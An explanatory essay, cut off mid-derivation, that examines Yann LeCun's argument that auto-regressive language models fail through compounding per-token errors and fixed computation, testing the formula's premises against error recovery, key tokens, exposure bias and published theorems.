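# Are auto-regressive language models limited by compounding error and fixed computation per token?

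## What is claimed against auto-regressive language models?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. The large language models (LLMs) behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are auto-regressive, which means that they produce text one small unit at a time, with each unit depending on all the units before it. Since 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that this procedure has built-in limits. He claims that nobody can make such models factual or controllable, that their chance of being correct falls exponentially with the length of the answer, and that they do too little computation to reason. Others have made similar arguments, but his version is repeated most often. LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta when he first made the case, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning (Columbia Engineering,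 *Meta's Yann LeCun asks how AIs will match and exceed human-level intelligence*).

### How such a model produces text

The unit of text is the token, which is a word or a part of a word. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually some tens or hundreds of thousands of them. Take a text made of the tokens x₁, x₂, and so on up to x_T. The probability of the whole text is then a product of next-token probabilities:

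P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The vertical bar means "given". This factorisation is an identity of probability theory, so it holds exactly for any distribution over texts, including the texts that people write. Engineers add a neural network that estimates each factor on the right-hand side.

One run of that network, from input to output, is called a forward pass. The tokens so far go in as lists of numbers, pass through a stack of layers, and come out as one score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns these scores into probabilities. A separate step, called sampling, then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program appends the token to the text and runs the network again on the result. Fleuret, in *Deep learning / 10.1. Auto-regression*, writes out this loop for his students as drawing x₁, then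 x₂ given x₁, then x₃ given both, and so on to the end.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The network might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.06, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (these numbers are invented). About one time in seventeen, the sampler draws "Sydney", and every later token then depends on a text that contains it. The basic sampling loop never deletes a token. The network also uses the same number of layers for every token, whether it is the last word of a nursery rhyme or the answer to a hard sum.

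A network learns its probabilities mainly through next-token prediction. Engineers run it over existing text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability of the token that came next at each position. Training therefore lowers the sum of −log P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) over trillions of positions.

Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model produces whole answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the tokens of highly rated answers more probable. The ratings may come from human preferences, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), or from an automated check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests.

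Chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes as tokens before its final answer. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. The model generates these extra tokens in the same loop as all the others, and each one requires another forward pass.

### Four claims

LeCun (2024) made the case most compactly in *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a lecture he gave at Harvard in March 2024. On two slides, both titled "Auto-Regressive Generative Models Suck!", he combined several assertions that amount to four claims, which rest on different grounds.

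The claim about facts is a single line: "They cannot be made factual, non-toxic, etc." LeCun was claiming that no amount of training would stop language models from making factual errors, which were already common knowledge in 2024. He has offered two explanations. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he attributed hallucinations (plausible but false statements produced by a model) to token-by-token generation itself, because every token carries some probability of taking the model out of the set of reasonable answers. Elsewhere in the Harvard deck, he blamed the models' limited knowledge of "the underlying reality". A model may write "Sydney" because the sampler drew an unlucky token or because the training text never settled the matter, and fixing one of these problems would not necessarily fix the other.

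LeCun wrote on his slide that auto-regressive language models "are not controllable", but gave no argument there. In the same deck he called for systems that are controllable and safe by design, "not by fine-tuning", and he used almost the same words in a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, which companies use to get a language model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. In LeCun's preferred design, engineers would write "guardrail" objectives that the system has to satisfy every time it picks an action. So he seems to call a system controllable if its behaviour is guaranteed on every input, whereas fine-tuning gives good behaviour on most inputs. He also told Fridman that training can only cover a tiny share of possible prompts, so somebody can always find one that breaks the model.

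The third claim is the famous one, because it comes with a formula. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then, according to the slide, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Beside the formula, LeCun drew a tree of all possible token sequences, with a smaller tree of correct answers inside it. Each token is a step along a branch, with a 1 − e chance of staying inside the smaller tree. An answer of n tokens has to stay inside at every step, so the chances multiply. If e is 1 per cent, an answer of 100 tokens is correct about 37 per cent of the time, and an answer of 500 tokens less than 1 per cent of the time. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) expresses this as a half-life, with the chance of a correct answer halving roughly every 70 tokens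 if e is 1 per cent and every 700 if e is 0.1 per cent. Better training lengthens the half-life, but the chance still falls exponentially with the length of the answer. This is why LeCun could write underneath that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

His wording around the formula varies a good deal. The slide refers to "correct" answers. In the podcast he spoke instead of the set of "reasonable" answers, and a moment later of the danger that an answer would be "nonsensical". An answer can be wrong in one detail and still be reasonable, so the value of e depends heavily on which standard is used. The slide also describes the probability as "diverging" exponentially, although (1 − e)ⁿ converges to zero. Presumably he means that the answer's path diverges from the tree of correct answers.

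The formula also assumes, among other things, that errors are independent from token to token, which LeCun told Fridman is "a very strong assumption". Fridman then asked whether the truth might exert a kind of gravitational pull, given how well the training text represents it. LeCun said no, citing the curse of dimensionality and the prompts that training never covers. That reply concerns which questions a model can handle, which is his point about control, and does not directly address what happens inside a long answer after one bad token.

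The fourth claim concerns computation. On the second Harvard slide, LeCun wrote that auto-regressive LLMs have "a constant number of computational steps between input and output" and therefore weak representational power, and that they "do not really reason" and do not really plan. He told Fridman that the computation that goes into an answer is the size of the network, "36 layers or 92 layers or whatever it is", multiplied by the number of tokens in the answer, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible to answer. People, by contrast, spend longer on harder problems. LeCun linked this to psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic System 1 thinking and slow, deliberate System 2 thinking, and classed language models as System 1.

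The slide and the interview also differ slightly here. The number of steps between input and output is constant on the slide, whereas in the interview LeCun describes computation as constant per token, with the total growing as more tokens are produced. By that account, a model that writes a long chain of thought before answering does more computation than one that answers at once.

These claims are separate, although LeCun's slides make them look like one argument centred on the formula. Even if the formula is wrong, the models could still be unreliable on facts because the training text lacked them. A model might be right about nearly everything people ask and still behave erratically when given a strange string of characters. The claim about computation concerns how hard a question is. Even a one-token answer, where errors can't compound, could take more computation than a single forward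 pass provides.

### From the 2023 debate to the September 2025 seminar

LeCun presented the argument about tokens in his opening statement at a public debate, *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?*, at New York University on 24 March 2023. According to the announcement by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, he spoke on the "yes" side with Brenden Lake and Jacob Browning, against David Chalmers, Ellie Pavlick and Gary Lupyan.

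At the debate, he also predicted that nobody in their right mind would be using auto-regressive models five years later, which would be March 2028. He repeated the prediction two months after the debate at Northeastern University. According to the notes in *Summary of Yann LeCun’s talk at Northeastern* (2023), he said auto-regressive LLMs had a very short shelf life and expected better things to replace them. The prediction is about what people will use, so it could fail even if all four claims were true, for instance if nothing better were available by then.

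LeCun put the argument on Twitter after the debate. A copy of the thread is preserved in a page of Japanese notes on Scrapbox, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* (roughly, "auto-regressive LLMs always err"). He called auto-regressive LLMs "exponentially diverging diffusion processes", gave the formula, and conceded that training can make e smaller. He added that RLHF may also make e smaller, but that tokens are still produced auto-regressively and so are still subject to the divergence. He said a real solution would have to make LLMs non-auto-regressive while keeping their fluency. He does not mention independence in the thread.

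Some writers date the formula earlier. Miranda, for example, names LeCun's 2022 position paper "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" as its most-cited source. This attribution looks mistaken. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Benzon's *Yann LeCun, A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an architecture for agents that learn to predict and plan, and does not mention the length of answers. In his Harvard slides, LeCun cites the 2022 paper for his proposed architecture, but on the formula slide he cites a May 2023 paper by Nouha Dziri, Yejin Choi and colleagues. The Twitter thread of March 2023 is a safer reference for the formula in LeCun's own words.

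The formula slide changed very little over the next two years. LeCun gave an earlier version of *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) at the University of Washington on 24 January 2024, and its formula slide matches the Harvard one word for word. Neither slide includes a condition on the errors. In the Fridman interview of 7 March 2024, LeCun called independence a very strong assumption. Three weeks later, he showed a Harvard audience the formula on a slide that omitted this assumption.

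LeCun eventually added the independence condition to his presentation. *Are LLMs Really Doomed?*, MCnad's critical reply to LeCun's keynote at the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, reports that LeCun qualified the claim there with "assuming independence of errors". By 10 September 2025 the qualification was on the slide itself, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade site that reported on his seminar at New York University's Center for Data Science that day. The slide gave the probability that an answer of length n is correct, "(assuming independence of errors)", as (1 − e)ⁿ. It still said that auto-regressive LLMs were "doomed", that they could not be made factual or controllable, and that the problem was not fixable without a major redesign. LeCun ended by telling the students that anyone interested in human-level AI should not work on LLMs.

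### What he presses in 2026

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta after twelve years, The Decoder reported. He is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that builds what he calls world models. In a talk that Brown University (2026) wrote up in April, he defined a world model as one that takes the current state of the world and an imagined action, and predicts the state that would follow. He remains a harsh critic of language models. In January, Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about* (2026) reported that he had called them a dead end. At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July, he granted that they are useful and handle sequences of symbols well, but denied that they lead to real intelligence, according to Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

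LeCun's fullest recent statement is his keynote at ECCV 2026, a computer vision conference. 雷峰网 published an edited Chinese text of it on 23 September, titled *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*. He still makes the claim about computation, in a sharper form. He argued that a network that passes its input through a stack of layers and outputs one token is only reacting, and that no reasoning takes place inside it while it produces that token. He now also describes chain of thought as a way to compensate for this lack by generating many more tokens than the answer needs.

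He has also conceded some points. In both 2024 decks he listed "Reasoning, planning, math" among the things auto-regressive LLMs are not good for, along with using tools such as search engines and calculators. In the 2026 keynote he granted that AI writes code, does mathematics, passes the bar exam and wins at the mathematical olympiad, but he no longer counts these as strong evidence of intelligence. In his view, someone who performs a task they have trained for is applying a recipe, whereas intelligence is shown by how someone handles a situation they have never met. He therefore asked the audience where the general-purpose household robot and the fully self-driving car are, given that a seventeen-year-old learns to drive in about twenty hours.

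LeCun now gives the compounding-error formula less prominence. The September 2025 seminar seems to be the last dated occasion on which he showed it, and it is hard to tell whether he has given it up or only stopped leading with it. His leading argument is now about the physical world. He told Fridman in 2024 that the method works for text because a vocabulary is finite, so a network can output a probability for every possible next token. He said it fails for video because nobody knows how to do the same usefully for every possible next frame. In a public debate with the physicist Adam Brown, he similarly argued that token prediction cannot capture a continuous physical world, according to The Decoder's summary.

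In his other argument, LeCun compares the data a young child takes in through the eyes with the text used to train an LLM. In the 2024 decks, a four-year-old had taken in 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes, about fifty times the LLM's 2 × 10¹³ bytes. In the September 2025 seminar the figures were 1.1 × 10¹⁴ for the child and 0.9 × 10¹⁴ for the text, and in the 2026 keynote both were around 10¹⁴. The two became roughly equal because training sets had grown and LeCun had cut his estimate of what each optic nerve fibre carries from ten bytes a second to one. He still draws much the same conclusion, that text alone will not produce human-level intelligence, however well a model scores in mathematics or programming. This is a claim about what text contains, so it would be just as true or false if language models wrote whole pages at once.

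## When does the chance of a correct answer fall exponentially with length?

LeCun's formula is algebraically correct, but whether it describes a real language model depends on its premises. He states the premise that errors are independent, but two unstated premises matter more. The error rate must stay above some fixed level however long the text gets, and errors must be permanent.

### From the tree to the formula

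LeCun's smaller tree consists of the correct answers and every partial text that could still become one. A model starts inside the tree with an empty text, and leaves the tree if it writes a token that rules out every correct answer. It can't return, because no further tokens can turn that text into a correct answer.

Let e_t be the chance that token t takes the answer out of the smaller tree, given that the first t − 1 tokens have kept it in. The probability of a correct answer is then

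P(correct) = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − e_n)

LeCun's formula is the special case in which all the e_t have the same value e. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) give about the simplest version of the result in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They assume that a question has a single correct response and that the model picks a wrong token at each position with probability ε if all earlier tokens are correct. The chance of reproducing a response of L tokens exactly is then about (1 − ε)^L.

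The formula can also run backwards, from a required success rate to a length. The horizon length is the number of steps a model completes without error at a stated success rate s, so the half-life of a correct answer is the horizon length at 50 per cent:

H = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

| Error rate per token | Correct at 100 tokens | Correct at 1,000 | Correct at 10,000 | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 99% success |
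|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 | 69 tokens | 1 token |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | 693 tokens | 10 tokens |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 6,931 tokens | 100 tokens |

For small e, ln(1 − e) is close to −e, so cutting the error rate tenfold increases the achievable length about tenfold at a given success rate. The required success rate matters just as much, as the last two columns show.

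People have drawn opposite conclusions from this arithmetic. A defender of LeCun complained that halving the error rate would be an outstanding feat, yet would only double the length of text a model can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the same horizon formula from the same premises and find it encouraging. Suppose accuracy per step rises from 99 to 99.5 per cent and then to 99.75. The number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without error roughly doubles each time, from 69 to 138 and then to 277, even though progress on a single-step test appears to be stalling because the second gain is half the first. Both views are fair, and which one matters depends on how fast e is falling and how long the useful tasks are.

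The formula can also apply to steps other than tokens. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) applies it to moves in puzzles, with an illustrative error rate of 5 per cent per move. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the player shifts a stack of N discs from one peg to another, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves. A small increase in the size of a problem can therefore greatly increase n, since three discs take 7 moves and seven discs take 127. On these assumptions, a model would solve the three-disc puzzle about 70 per cent of the time and the seven-disc puzzle about 0.15 per cent of the time.

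### Independence is the wrong worry

The product of the (1 − e_t) is exact for any model, even if its errors are not independent, because each e_t is already conditional on everything before it, like the factors in the factorisation of a text's probability. For example, the errors of a model that writes only nonsense after its first mistake are strongly dependent. But if its error rate before that mistake is always e, its chance of a flawless answer is still (1 − e)ⁿ, because what happens after the first mistake can't affect whether there was one.

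Independence also doesn't guarantee exponential decay, because independent errors can become rarer as the text goes on. LeCun added "assuming independence of errors" to his slide, but his claim instead needs the error rate to be constant, or at least not to fall toward zero.

*Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles* makes a related mistake. It defends the independence assumption by arguing that correlated errors could only lower the success rate, so the formula gives an upper bound. But correlation can also raise the success rate. Suppose each of two steps goes wrong in 10 per cent of runs. If the errors are independent, 81 per cent of runs are flawless. If they always occur together, 90 per cent are, because the same number of errors falls on fewer runs. If 10 per cent is instead the error rate after a correct step, exactly 81 per cent of runs are flawless, whether or not the errors are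 correlated.

An exponential fall needs e_t to stay at or above some positive number ε, in which case P(correct) is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Without that lower bound, P(correct) can fall much more slowly. For example, if the error rate is 10 per cent at the first token and falls in proportion to 1/t, so that e_t = 0.1/t, the chance of a correct answer is 59 per cent at 100 tokens, 47 per cent at 1,000 and 37 per cent at 10,000. This is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in length reduces the chance by about a fifth. If the error rate falls faster, as 0.1/t², the e_t have a finite sum and P(correct) stays above 84 per cent however long the answer is.

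In some texts, e_t may fall, because once a story has named its heroine or a program has declared its variables, much of what follows is easier to get right. It may also rise, since a longer text gives the model more to keep track of. *Rethinking External Slow-Thinking* (2025) assumes a steep rise, in which each reasoning step beyond a certain depth is about 2.7 times less likely to be correct than the one before, even when the previous step was right. If the first five steps are certain, the next three succeed 37, 14 and 5 per cent of the time, and the chance of getting all eight right is about 0.25 per cent. This is a much faster fall than exponential decay, but it follows from a curve hypothesised for convenience after looking at how information declines along a chain of reasoning. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also fits an error rate that can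 grow with the length of the task. The chance of a correct answer could therefore be higher or lower than the formula gives.

A mixture of easy and hard questions alone makes (1 − e)ⁿ too low for long answers if e is the average error rate. Suppose a model never errs on half of all questions and has an error rate of 2 per cent per token on the other half. The average at the start is 1 per cent, so the formula gives 0.004 per cent of answers correct at 1,000 tokens, but the actual figure is 50 per cent. After a few hundred tokens, nearly all the answers that are still correct are answers to easy questions, so the error rate among them falls towards zero although no question has become easier.

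The error rate per token almost always has some floor above zero, as a defender of LeCun could point out. The formula that turns a network's scores into probabilities gives every token some chance, and a finite network's scores usually have bounds, so that chance has a minimum. Plain sampling will therefore pick a disastrous token eventually. But the minimum may be tiny. At an error rate of one in a billion, a model would have even odds of producing about 690 million tokens without a mistake. The chance of a correct answer can therefore fall exponentially with length, yet too slowly to matter at any length people care about.

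### When errors can be undone

A model might answer the earlier question about the capital of Australia with "It's Sydney. No, that's wrong, it's Canberra." Did the word "Sydney" take the answer out of the smaller tree?

Whether "It's Sydney" counts as a fatal error depends on the grader. If the grader accepts a corrected answer, "It's Sydney" still had a correct continuation, so the text never left the tree of correct answers. Errors are then permanent by definition, but e counts only errors that no later token can repair, and these may be far rarer than ordinary slips. If the grader requires every token to be correct, "Sydney" is fatal and e is the rate of ordinary slips, but the formula no longer gives the chance that the reader ends up with the right answer. The argument looks most alarming when someone combines the rate of ordinary slips with the assumption that no error can be repaired.

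A simple model with two states shows how much this matters. At each token an answer is either on track or off track. An answer on track goes off with probability e, and one that is off track gets back on with probability r, the recovery rate. If s_n is the chance of being on track after n tokens, then

s_n = (1 − e) · s_{n−1} + r · (1 − s_{n−1})

The first term covers answers that stay on track, and the second covers those that return. As n grows, s_n approaches r/(r + e), the level at which as many answers return to the track as leave it. With an error rate of 1 per cent and a recovery rate of 10 per cent, this is about 91 per cent. Starting from an empty text, the chance of being on track is 94 per cent after ten tokens and 91 per cent after fifty, where it stays. Without recovery, it would be 0.004 per cent after 1,000 tokens.

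The chance that every token is correct is still 0.004 per cent in this model. A typical answer of 1,000 tokens goes off track about nine times and recovers each time. The result is also sensitive to the recovery rate, r. The chance of being on track settles at 50 per cent if recovery is as frequent as error, and at 9 per cent if it is ten times rarer. Any constant recovery rate above zero keeps this chance from falling to zero, but if the rate is small, the chance settles too low to be useful.

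This model was published before most of the public argument, in the paper by Nouha Dziri and colleagues that LeCun cites on his formula slide. *Faith and Fate* (2023) studies how language models handle multiplication, logic puzzles and other problems with many steps. One of its two main propositions concerns independent sub-calculations and gives the familiar (1 − ε)ⁿ. The other concerns a function that a model applies repeatedly to its own output, and it includes a chance c of recovering from a mistake. The long-run probability of success is then at most c/(c + ε), the same expression as in the two-state model.

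Dziri and colleagues argue that c is much smaller than ε, which brings the ceiling close to zero. This is reasonable in their setting, because the only way they consider for a model to recover from an error is by luck, when it applies the next step to a wrong number and happens to get the right result. A model could also recover by rereading its working and noticing the mistake, and their argument gives no reason to think that c is small in that case.

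Their experiments also show that a final answer can be correct even when some of the steps are wrong. They tested models on multiplying a four-digit number by a two-digit number, a size absent from the training examples. Among the correct products, 82.3 per cent had at least one error in the written working. The researchers attribute this to memorisation, with the model recalling the product rather than computing it, so the result is not evidence that models notice their mistakes.

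Recovery can also come from outside the model. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that if a model is accurate at each step, a program wrapped around it could check for errors, back up and try again. With e at 1 per cent and a perfect checker, a model that writes 1,000 tokens in one go and starts over after every failure needs about 23,000 attempts on average. If the checker instead inspects every block of 100 tokens and discards only the bad ones, each block needs fewer than three attempts on average, and the whole answer takes about 2,700 tokens. If the checker misses a tenth of the bad blocks, the chance of a correct answer is about 20 per cent, and it still falls exponentially as the text gets longer, though much more slowly than without a checker.

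### Do only a few tokens matter?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the formula from another side. They object to giving every token the same error rate. Most tokens, they argue, follow almost automatically from grammar and from what the text has already established. A few "key tokens" carry the factual claims, the logical connections and the changes of topic. With k key tokens in a text of n, they write

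P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non the much lower rate on the rest. If e_non is close enough to zero to ignore, only k matters.

This is surely a better description of text than a uniform error rate, but the chance of success still falls exponentially with n if k grows in proportion to n. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesise that k grows more slowly. If it grows like the square root of n, a text of 10,000 tokens has about 100 key tokens, and with a 1 per cent error rate on each of them the chance of success is 37 per cent. If k never exceeds 50, the chance at the same error rate never falls below 60 per cent.

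However, the evidence they cite suggests that key tokens make up a fixed share of the text. Their main source is a measurement by Fang and colleagues, who found that about 9 per cent of the tokens in natural text depend appreciably on distant context. If 9 per cent of tokens are key, then k is 0.09n and the decay is still exponential, but slower. With a 1 per cent error rate on key tokens and none elsewhere, the chance of a correct answer is 40 per cent at 1,000 tokens and about 0.01 per cent at 10,000. The decay is slower only because this calculation assumes fewer errors overall. If the model makes as many errors as before, all on key tokens, e_key is about 11 per cent and the chance at 1,000 tokens is no better than LeCun's.

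They also rely on a method that compresses a model's context by 99 per cent while losing less than 1.5 per cent of accuracy, which they say requires the number of key tokens to be effectively bounded. But the remaining 1 per cent grows in proportion to the text. The method also concerns how much a model needs to read, not how many consequential choices it makes while writing. In a long sum, for example, each digit may depend only on its neighbours, but a single wrong digit still makes the total wrong.

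A bounded k seems plausible for some tasks. An essay may depend on a few decisions, with the rest elaborating on them. A bounded k is much less plausible for a large program or a long calculation, where each new part can introduce new errors. The error rate on ordinary tokens also has to fall fast enough for its sum to stay finite. The paper claims only that this rate "approaches zero", which doesn't guarantee a finite sum. It acknowledges that nobody has measured k, e_key and e_non together on one benchmark, and that its predicted curves are argued from supporting evidence rather than fitted to data.

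Majority voting, which samples several chains of thought and takes the most common answer, raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 17.9 percentage points. A model with uniform, compounding errors could produce such gains, although Arbuzov and colleagues also argue that it could not. If 37 per cent of the chains are flawless and the other 63 per cent scatter over dozens of wrong answers, the right answer wins the vote easily. Voting only stops working when flawless chains are so rare that some wrong answer is more common, which would usually be the case if 0.004 per cent were flawless.

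### The LessWrong exchange

The objection from self-correction was already central to a 2023 discussion on LessWrong, a forum where people debate reasoning and AI. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes a commenter called Razied, the defender of LeCun who complained about halving the error rate. Razied argues that a language model, having learned from human text, treats its own tokens as though a person had written them. Suppose it is writing chess analysis and claims that a player has captured the queen when the queen is still on the board. This mistake is rare in chess books, so the model is continuing a kind of text it did not see in training, and it carries on as if the capture had happened.

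Razied thought that preventing this would take a dataset of model mistakes and their corrections, many times bigger than the internet. But Razied also said that auto-regression isn't the cause, because a model trained on enough of its own corrected mistakes would stay coherent for a long time. This is a large concession, since LeCun's slide called for a major redesign and Razied was asking only for different training data. The post's author added that the data might only need to cover small deviations, if a model can correct these before they grow.

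The best-known reply in the thread, which Arbuzov and colleagues attribute to the pseudonymous essayist Gwern, is that LeCun is "trivially wrong" because "inner monologue works". Inner monologue here means what people now call chain of thought. A model can write down a wrong estimate, revise it and finish with the right answer, so the probability of error goes up and then comes down. One such case refutes LeCun's argument if the argument requires that probability to rise with every token.

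Gwern is right about final answers, but LeCun's formula still holds for flawless texts, since a text that contains a mistake can't become flawless by getting longer. Gwern's point shows that errors aren't always permanent. It doesn't show how often models recover from them, which is the important quantity in the two-state model. If a model corrected 1% of the errors it had a chance to correct, its errors wouldn't all be permanent, but it would still be hopeless at long answers if it had only one chance to correct each error.

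The discussion then moved to a more mathematical version of the argument. A commenter on LeCun's side compared the true process that generates human text, p, with the model's approximation, q. If the two differ at all, the commenter argued, a long text sampled from q becomes exponentially less probable under p than a typical human text of the same length. The ratio shrinks like exp(−nτ), where

τ = D(q‖p) + H(q) − H(p)

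H is the entropy per token, a measure of how unpredictable a source is, and D(q‖p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much q differs from p. τ can be negative, although the commenter said it is definitely positive. Let p be a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, and let q always produce heads. A run of heads from q is more probable under p than a typical sequence from p, so τ is negative. Engineers can also lower τ for a language model by making it favour its most probable tokens.

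Even when τ is positive, an improbable text can still be correct. If two competent authors have slightly different habits, the probability that one would write the other's text falls exponentially with its length. The post's author made essentially this reply, saying that the ratio should shrink when comparing any two distributions over many variables, and that people care about whether each step makes sense given the ones before. The original argument does establish that a model's long outputs can drift away from the text it trained on. Whether their quality also falls depends on how well the model handles unfamiliar text.

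Razied tried the chess example again with GPT-4, which was OpenAI's newest model at the time. In the game reproduced in the thread, GPT-4 reached its twenty-fifth move, where it proposed three illegal ways to recapture a rook. Its predecessor had failed considerably earlier.

### A theorem for LeCun's side

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives the pessimistic case a more general form. Majumdar measures how far an output is from a reference answer by a distance d, and accepts the output if d stays within a tolerance η. For a computer program, d could be the number of failed tests. The main result on length is that the chance of an acceptable output of L tokens is at most

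γ(L) · exp(−εL)

Here ε is a lower bound on the error rate. The factor γ(L) is at most 1 and represents an extra penalty for drift, since early errors reduce the output's tolerance for later ones.

Majumdar derives the exponential decay by assuming both premises that LeCun left unstated. The first is that, as long as an output is within tolerance, the next token has at least probability ε of breaking the tolerance on its own. The second, which Majumdar calls monotonicity, is that extending two texts never reduces the distance between them, so an earlier error "is not undone by later tokens". The theorem makes the argument precise and, unlike LeCun's slide, allows for paraphrase and partial credit, but it can't support the premises because it assumes them.

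Monotonicity fails in an ordinary case of chain of thought. Suppose the distance is 0 if the last number in a text is right and 1 if it is wrong. If a model writes that 17 × 24 is 398, checks its work, and writes 408, the distance falls from 1 to 0, which violates monotonicity. The assumption fits live interpreting much better, because an interpreter can't take back a sentence that listeners have already heard.

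The floor is also hard to justify in general. Majumdar bases it on ambiguity in the task, but says that in arithmetic and formal proofs the question fully determines the answer. For those tasks, any floor has to come from the model's unreliability, which training might reduce. Majumdar also notes that if d measures meaning rather than wording, drift begins only when the model has produced something from which it can no longer reach the target. This is again the lenient reading of the tree, where e counts only irreparable errors.

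Majumdar also argues that errors do less damage in code than in poetry, because a line of code depends mostly on nearby lines, whereas a poem has to cohere as a whole. The proposition behind this appealing idea is too weak to support it. It shows that the drift penalty for code shrinks no faster than one exponential and that the penalty for poetry shrinks at least as fast as another, but it doesn't compare the two rates, so code could fare just as badly. A separate proposition shows that a perfect checker, which resets the text whenever it finds a deviation, reduces the drift penalty. Majumdar thinks this works for code, because a program can check syntax and types during generation, but not for poetry, because a line's value may depend on lines not yet written.

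### How to test the premises

Miranda proposes to settle the question by measuring how a model's success rate changes with the length of its output, using a strict checker such as the one for proofs written in the language Lean. The test is whether (1 − e)ⁿ or a two-state chain with recovery fits the results better, with a constant success rate as a baseline. If the chain fits better, Miranda argues, the useful comparison is between auto-regressive models with and without a checker, rather than between auto-regressive models and some other kind. The published proposal includes no data.

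A test like this could show that the formula fails for a given system, but a good fit for the chain would not prove that the model recovers from errors. A curve may flatten because of recovery, an error rate that falls as the text goes on, or a mixture of easy and hard questions. To tell these apart, researchers have to insert an error and see what the model writes next. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, tried this informally by giving a small model a sentence in which Mark Zuckerberg was the chief executive of Apple. The model sometimes corrected the claim at once and sometimes continued as if it were true.

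## Does training on next-token prediction make errors grow with length?

A model that carries on as though Mark Zuckerberg ran Apple may do so because of its training. During next-token prediction, the text before each position always comes from the training data, whatever the model would have written there itself. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the model later writes an answer, the text before each position includes its own tokens, some of which may be wrong. This mismatch is called exposure bias. The worry is that one wrong token leaves the model with a text unlike anything in its training, which makes another wrong token more likely. In the two-state model, the recovery rate would then be close to zero. (If a model does make more errors once its context contains some, researchers call that self-conditioning.)

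### The car that drifts off the road

Robotics researchers encountered this problem well before language models became popular. In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation, treating each one as a separate example.

Suppose a program learns to drive from recordings of a careful driver whose car is nearly always in the middle of its lane. The driver never had to steer back from the verge, so the recordings don't show how to do it. If a small steering error takes the program's car towards the verge, the program has few examples to go on, and its next action is likely to be worse.

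Next-token prediction is behaviour cloning applied to text. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the experts are the people who wrote the training data.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total penalty from such errors can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Let ε_t be the chance that the program's action at step t differs from the expert's, in the situations the expert's own driving leads to. Let ε be the average of ε_t over all T steps, which is what a test on recordings not used in training would measure.

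Until its first mistake, the program is wherever the expert would have been, so it loses nothing. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t. At worst, everything goes wrong from then on, which costs up to 1 for each of the T − t + 1 steps that are left. Therefore

extra cost ≤ ε₁·T + ε₂·(T − 1) + … + ε_T·1 ≤ T·(ε₁ + … + ε_T) = εT²

One factor of T comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can ruin. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent at every step, a model would in the worst case lose an average of about 5 steps in a sequence of 100 and about 370 in a sequence of 1,000. If each mistake ruined only its own step, the average losses would be 0.1 steps and 1 step.

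Like LeCun's formula, this worst case assumes that mistakes are permanent, but it describes the expected cost rather than the chance of a flawless drive. That chance falls exponentially with length. The expected cost grows roughly as the square of the length while mistakes are rare, then approaches its maximum of T.

### A bound that does not grow with length

Ross and Bagnell's argument takes the error rate as given. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, looked instead at how accurate a model becomes after training on a given number of examples. Their results are much more favourable to next-token prediction.

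The analysis uses the Hellinger distance to compare two distributions over whole texts. The squared distance is the sum, over all possible texts, of the squared difference between the square roots of a text's probabilities under the two distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if no text is possible under both. If a grader gives every text a score between 0 and 1, the model's average score can fall short of the average for human text by at most the Hellinger distance between the model's distribution and the distribution of human text.

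Let the training data be N complete texts, drawn independently from the true distribution. Training picks, from a class of M possible models, the one that gives those texts the highest probability. If the true distribution is itself in the class, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2·ln(M/δ) / N

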